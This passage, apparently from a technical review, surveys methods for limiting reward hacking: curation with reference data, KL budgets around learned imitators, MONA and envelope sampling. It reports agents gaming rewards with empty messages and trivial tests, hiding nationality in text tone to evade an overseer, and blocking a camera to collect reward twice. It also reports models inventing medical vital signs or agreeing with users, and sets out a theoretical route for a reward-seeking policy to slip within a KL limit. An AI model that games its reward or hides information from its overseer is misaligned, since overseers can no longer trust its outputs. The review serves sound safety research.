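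The loop still improves on the reference distribution. Ferbach and colleagues prove a minimum gain in the average of e^r, where r is the users' reward. When users choose among four outputs and the picked outputs make up 20% of the training data, that minimum is about 13% of the gain guaranteed by a first round of training on picked outputs alone. The guaranteed gain is smaller because most of the training data pulls the model back to where it started.

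They also tested the idea on CIFAR-10 images, with a simulated user who favored images that a classifier could label confidently. Retraining only on the chosen images made some of the ten classes much more common than others. When two thirds of the training images were real, the classes stayed roughly even, and the average reward rose before levelling off.

Reference data gives less protection when some users are malicious. Wei and Zhang prove a similar lower bound on reward for such loops, but if the malicious choices oppose real preferences, the bound falls below the average reward of the real data, so the model may end up worse than with no curation. This fits their experiment, in which a limited amount of real data didn't offset the attack. If the curated share is small enough, the cap on the likelihood ratio would still hold, because choosing one of K outputs can make any output at most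 K times as likely, whoever chooses.

The developer also needs a source that selection hasn't already changed. Ferbach and colleagues point out that large web datasets already contain model-generated images, many of which people selected.

### A small KL budget around a learned imitator

Many developers use a KL penalty to keep reinforcement learning close to a base policy, but some do not. *Elastic Horizon* (2026), for example, trained agents on long tool-use tasks with the penalty set to zero. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that even a strict limit on the total KL may offer little protection, because the base policy is itself a learned imitation of people.

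Training an imitator fits its predictions to what people do, but the imitator may still do things people wouldn't. Suppose trusted people never take a certain action, but the training data doesn't rule it out, so the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the people.

The main theorem shows how an agent could exploit this uncertainty. It assumes an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of human behavior and gives each one an initial weight of 2^−L, where L is the length in bits of the program that expresses it. This is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical form of prediction that no computer can carry out exactly. The proof goes roughly as follows:

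1. Take any program that predicts people well. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until some event E happens, and then searches for actions with nearly the highest possible reward.
2. The second program is longer by only Δ bits, enough to describe the event, the reward and the search. Its initial weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times that of the first.
3. If E has never happened, both programs have made identical predictions so far. No amount of human data can have changed their relative weights.
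4. When E happens, the imitator still gives the reward-seeking behavior a weight of at least about 2^−Δ. An agent that adopts this behavior uses at most about Δ bits of KL over the rest of its life.

The limit doesn't grow with the number of actions that follow, because later actions fit the reward-seeking program and so add little KL. The agent can also wait for a suitable event. More training data helps only by making simple new events harder to find. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

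As with other rare outcomes, a KL budget protects less here than a cap on the likelihood ratio. Suppose Δ is 50 and the imitator gives the reward-seeking policy a probability of 2^−50. With a total KL of 6.6 bits, the agent could adopt that policy about 14% of the time. Capping the likelihood ratio at 100, whose base-2 logarithm is also about 6.6, keeps the probability below one in ten trillion. But a thousand top-half acceptances only cap the ratio at 2^1000, which is too large to limit the probability of this policy.

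The theorem shows that a dangerous policy fits within the limit, but not that training will find it. Real language models also aren't ideal Bayesian imitators. Cohen and colleagues therefore looked for the same pattern in Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The agent was rewarded for how positive the student's replies were, as scored by a small model. Instead of using a penalty, they built a hard limit on the total KL of each conversation into the agent, either 10 nats (14 bits) or 20 nats (29 bits). They trained seven agents and discarded one that had learned too little.

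The agents, acting as the teacher, learned to send empty messages. The student tended to send an empty reply, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The agents used much of their KL budget to start this pattern in the first few messages, and continuing it used very little more. With a 20-nat budget, they also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the original model's teaching better in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agents and 89% with the 20-nat agents.

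A 10-nat budget corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence, so the agents were probably further from human behavior than from Mixtral's imitation of it. Silence is a mild failure, not a search for maximum reward, so the experiment supports only part of the theory.

The experiment also shows why per-step limits can mislead. When the researchers lengthened the conversation without raising the total KL budget, the average KL per token (a word or part of a word) fell. With a budget of 10 nats, empty messages were still about as frequent as in the shorter conversation, and with 20 nats they were more frequent. The agent needed to establish the pattern only once, and a longer conversation gave it more time to continue. Cohen and colleagues recommend tracking the total KL instead of the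 average per token.

One proposed remedy is an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. It keeps a set of the most plausible models of human behavior and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. The leftover probability is the chance that it asks a person for help.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the file | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
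| Run the tests | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Delete the backups | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Ask for help | | | | 0.22 |

An equal average of the models would give deletion a probability of 1%, which later selection could raise. The cautious imitator gives it zero, and later selection with a finite likelihood ratio can't raise that. If the true human policy is one of the models, the imitator never gives an action more probability than people do, so any upper limit on KL or on the likelihood ratio relative to the imitator also holds relative to the human policy.

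One drawback is that the system sometimes stops and waits for a person, though these requests become rarer over time, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. A more serious problem is that nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a realistic task. Several ordinary models could stand in for the set of explanations, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same explanation.

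### Training each step on foresight

Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA, limits what selection can favor, but not how much selection occurs. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an early action more likely if a high reward comes later, even if nobody understands the connection. MONA instead trains each action on its immediate reward plus the overseer's approval (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, *MONA*, 2025). Approval is the overseer's estimate, made without seeing what happens next, of how much the action will help with the rest of the task.

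In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for writing tests depended on whether each test was correct, not on whether the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that its code could easily pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate tests. With MONA and the same rewards for each step, the measured reward was lower but the code was better.

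In a second experiment, the model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances more critically for some applicants. The model trained with MONA didn't do this, and its decisions were about as accurate as they could be without knowing nationality.

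The method depends on approval not being based on outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model finish each loan task and used the result as approval for the first step, the model went back to hiding nationality in the summary.

MONA only removes compounding that is driven by later rewards. Suppose position 20 in the corridor contains a switch that gives the agent a huge undeserved reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning would reinforce all 20 steps towards it. MONA would not, unless the overseer already thought that stepping forward was useful. In the original corridor, though, no later reward was involved and the scorer preferred every forward step for its own sake, so MONA would still take the agent to position 20. For the same reason, it wouldn't prevent the budget overrun from premium purchases or the pair of code edits that together removed a safety check.

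A filter that scores each step without seeing outcomes is already short-sighted in this sense. A threshold on the whole episode is not short-sighted, because it can favor a sequence whose early steps set up a misleading score at the end. It protects against this by limiting how much more likely such a sequence can become.

MONA also doesn't prevent single actions that fool the overseer, such as writing code that looks up the expected test answers, and training can make such actions more common with every update. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) provides some evidence that these tricks persist in longer tasks. A reward model scored each of a chatbot's replies in simulated conversations, and training used the average score. The chatbot learned some of the same tricks as in single-reply training, including asking several questions at once.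 This training wasn't MONA, but a chatbot can learn a trick that earns a high score within one reply without being optimized across several replies.

There is little independent evidence on MONA. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) revisits the original study's third environment, a small grid where an agent can block a camera and then collect a reward twice. The original study's released results show cheating in 91.5% of runs with ordinary reinforcement learning and in none with MONA. Heath checked those results without repeating the full training.

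The original agent was trained with perfect approval, computed from a policy known to behave well. Heath's experiments replaced this with approval from simple trained classifiers. The best agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps instead of about a million, so it may have avoided cheating only because it had learned very little. These experiments leave open whether MONA still works when the overseer is imperfect and training is long.

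Under MONA, an agent can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see why its steps are useful. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. In 2025 they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for systems at the time. They also warn that each step must be too small to do unacceptable damage, which may severely restrict a very capable agent.

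### Labelling the outputs that training will reach

A developer can also repair the scorer before selecting on it. People usually check a scorer on typical outputs, where rare errors seldom appear. In the example with outputs A, B and C, the overrated C has a base probability of 2%, so eight base samples include it only 15% of the time. If optimization raised C's probability to 50%, eight samples from the optimized model would almost certainly include it.

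Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, develop this idea into a method called envelope sampling:

1. Optimize a copy of the model against the current scorer.
2. Sample outputs from that copy, giving extra weight to those it still produces rarely.
3. Ask experts to rate the sample, and use the ratings to correct the scorer.
4. Train the original model against the corrected scorer.

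The theory uses the largest likelihood ratio in a new role. Let h be the true reward, r the corrected score and β the strength of optimization, where training multiplies each output's probability by e^(βr) and rescales. The shortfall from training on the true reward, counting the KL penalty, is at most

(β/2)·C·Var(h − r),

where the variance of the remaining errors is over the outputs that experts could have been asked to rate. C is the largest likelihood ratio between any model that training might plausibly produce and the distribution of outputs sent for rating. If training can make an output common but the experts almost never see it, C is huge. The envelope is the sampling distribution with the smallest worst-case C. It takes the highest probability that any plausible final model would give each output, then rescales these values to add up to 1.

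In one test, a model answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time, but the scorer rewarded agreement with the user, and optimizing against it raised the error rate to 37.7%. Correcting the scorer with 256 ratings of ordinary outputs left the error rate above 33%, while correcting it with 256 ratings of envelope samples lowered the rate to 2.1%.

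A more realistic test had a model write notes summarizing medical visits. The scorer rewarded complete notes, so the model learned to invent vital signs such as blood pressure. The researchers gave eight rated notes to a language model, which rewrote the scoring rules. The ratings came from a language model instead of the physicians who would normally provide them. When the eight notes came from ordinary outputs, the share of notes with at least three invented vital signs still rose from 1.6% to 19.8% during training, compared with a share of 1.0% when the eight came from the envelope.

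Much of this benefit may come from rating optimized outputs, even without the extra weighting. In another test on the medical notes, the researchers skipped the weighting and rated plain samples from the optimized copy. Severe fabrication appeared in 1 of 192 final notes, compared with 4 for the envelope and 29 for ordinary outputs. Refitting the reward model between rounds of RLHF already uses samples of this kind. The weighting helped more in a simulation where the scorer overrated four bad outputs by different amounts. Plain samples came mostly from the worst of the four, so the other three errors remained.

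The guarantee requires the true reward and the corrected score to both be fairly close to the original scorer, and a developer typically can't verify this. It also covers only a chosen strength of optimization. Repeated retraining on a fixed reward goes beyond that strength, so the developer would need new ratings of the outputs that the stronger optimization favors. Dandapanthula and colleagues haven't yet tested repeated rounds of correction and training.
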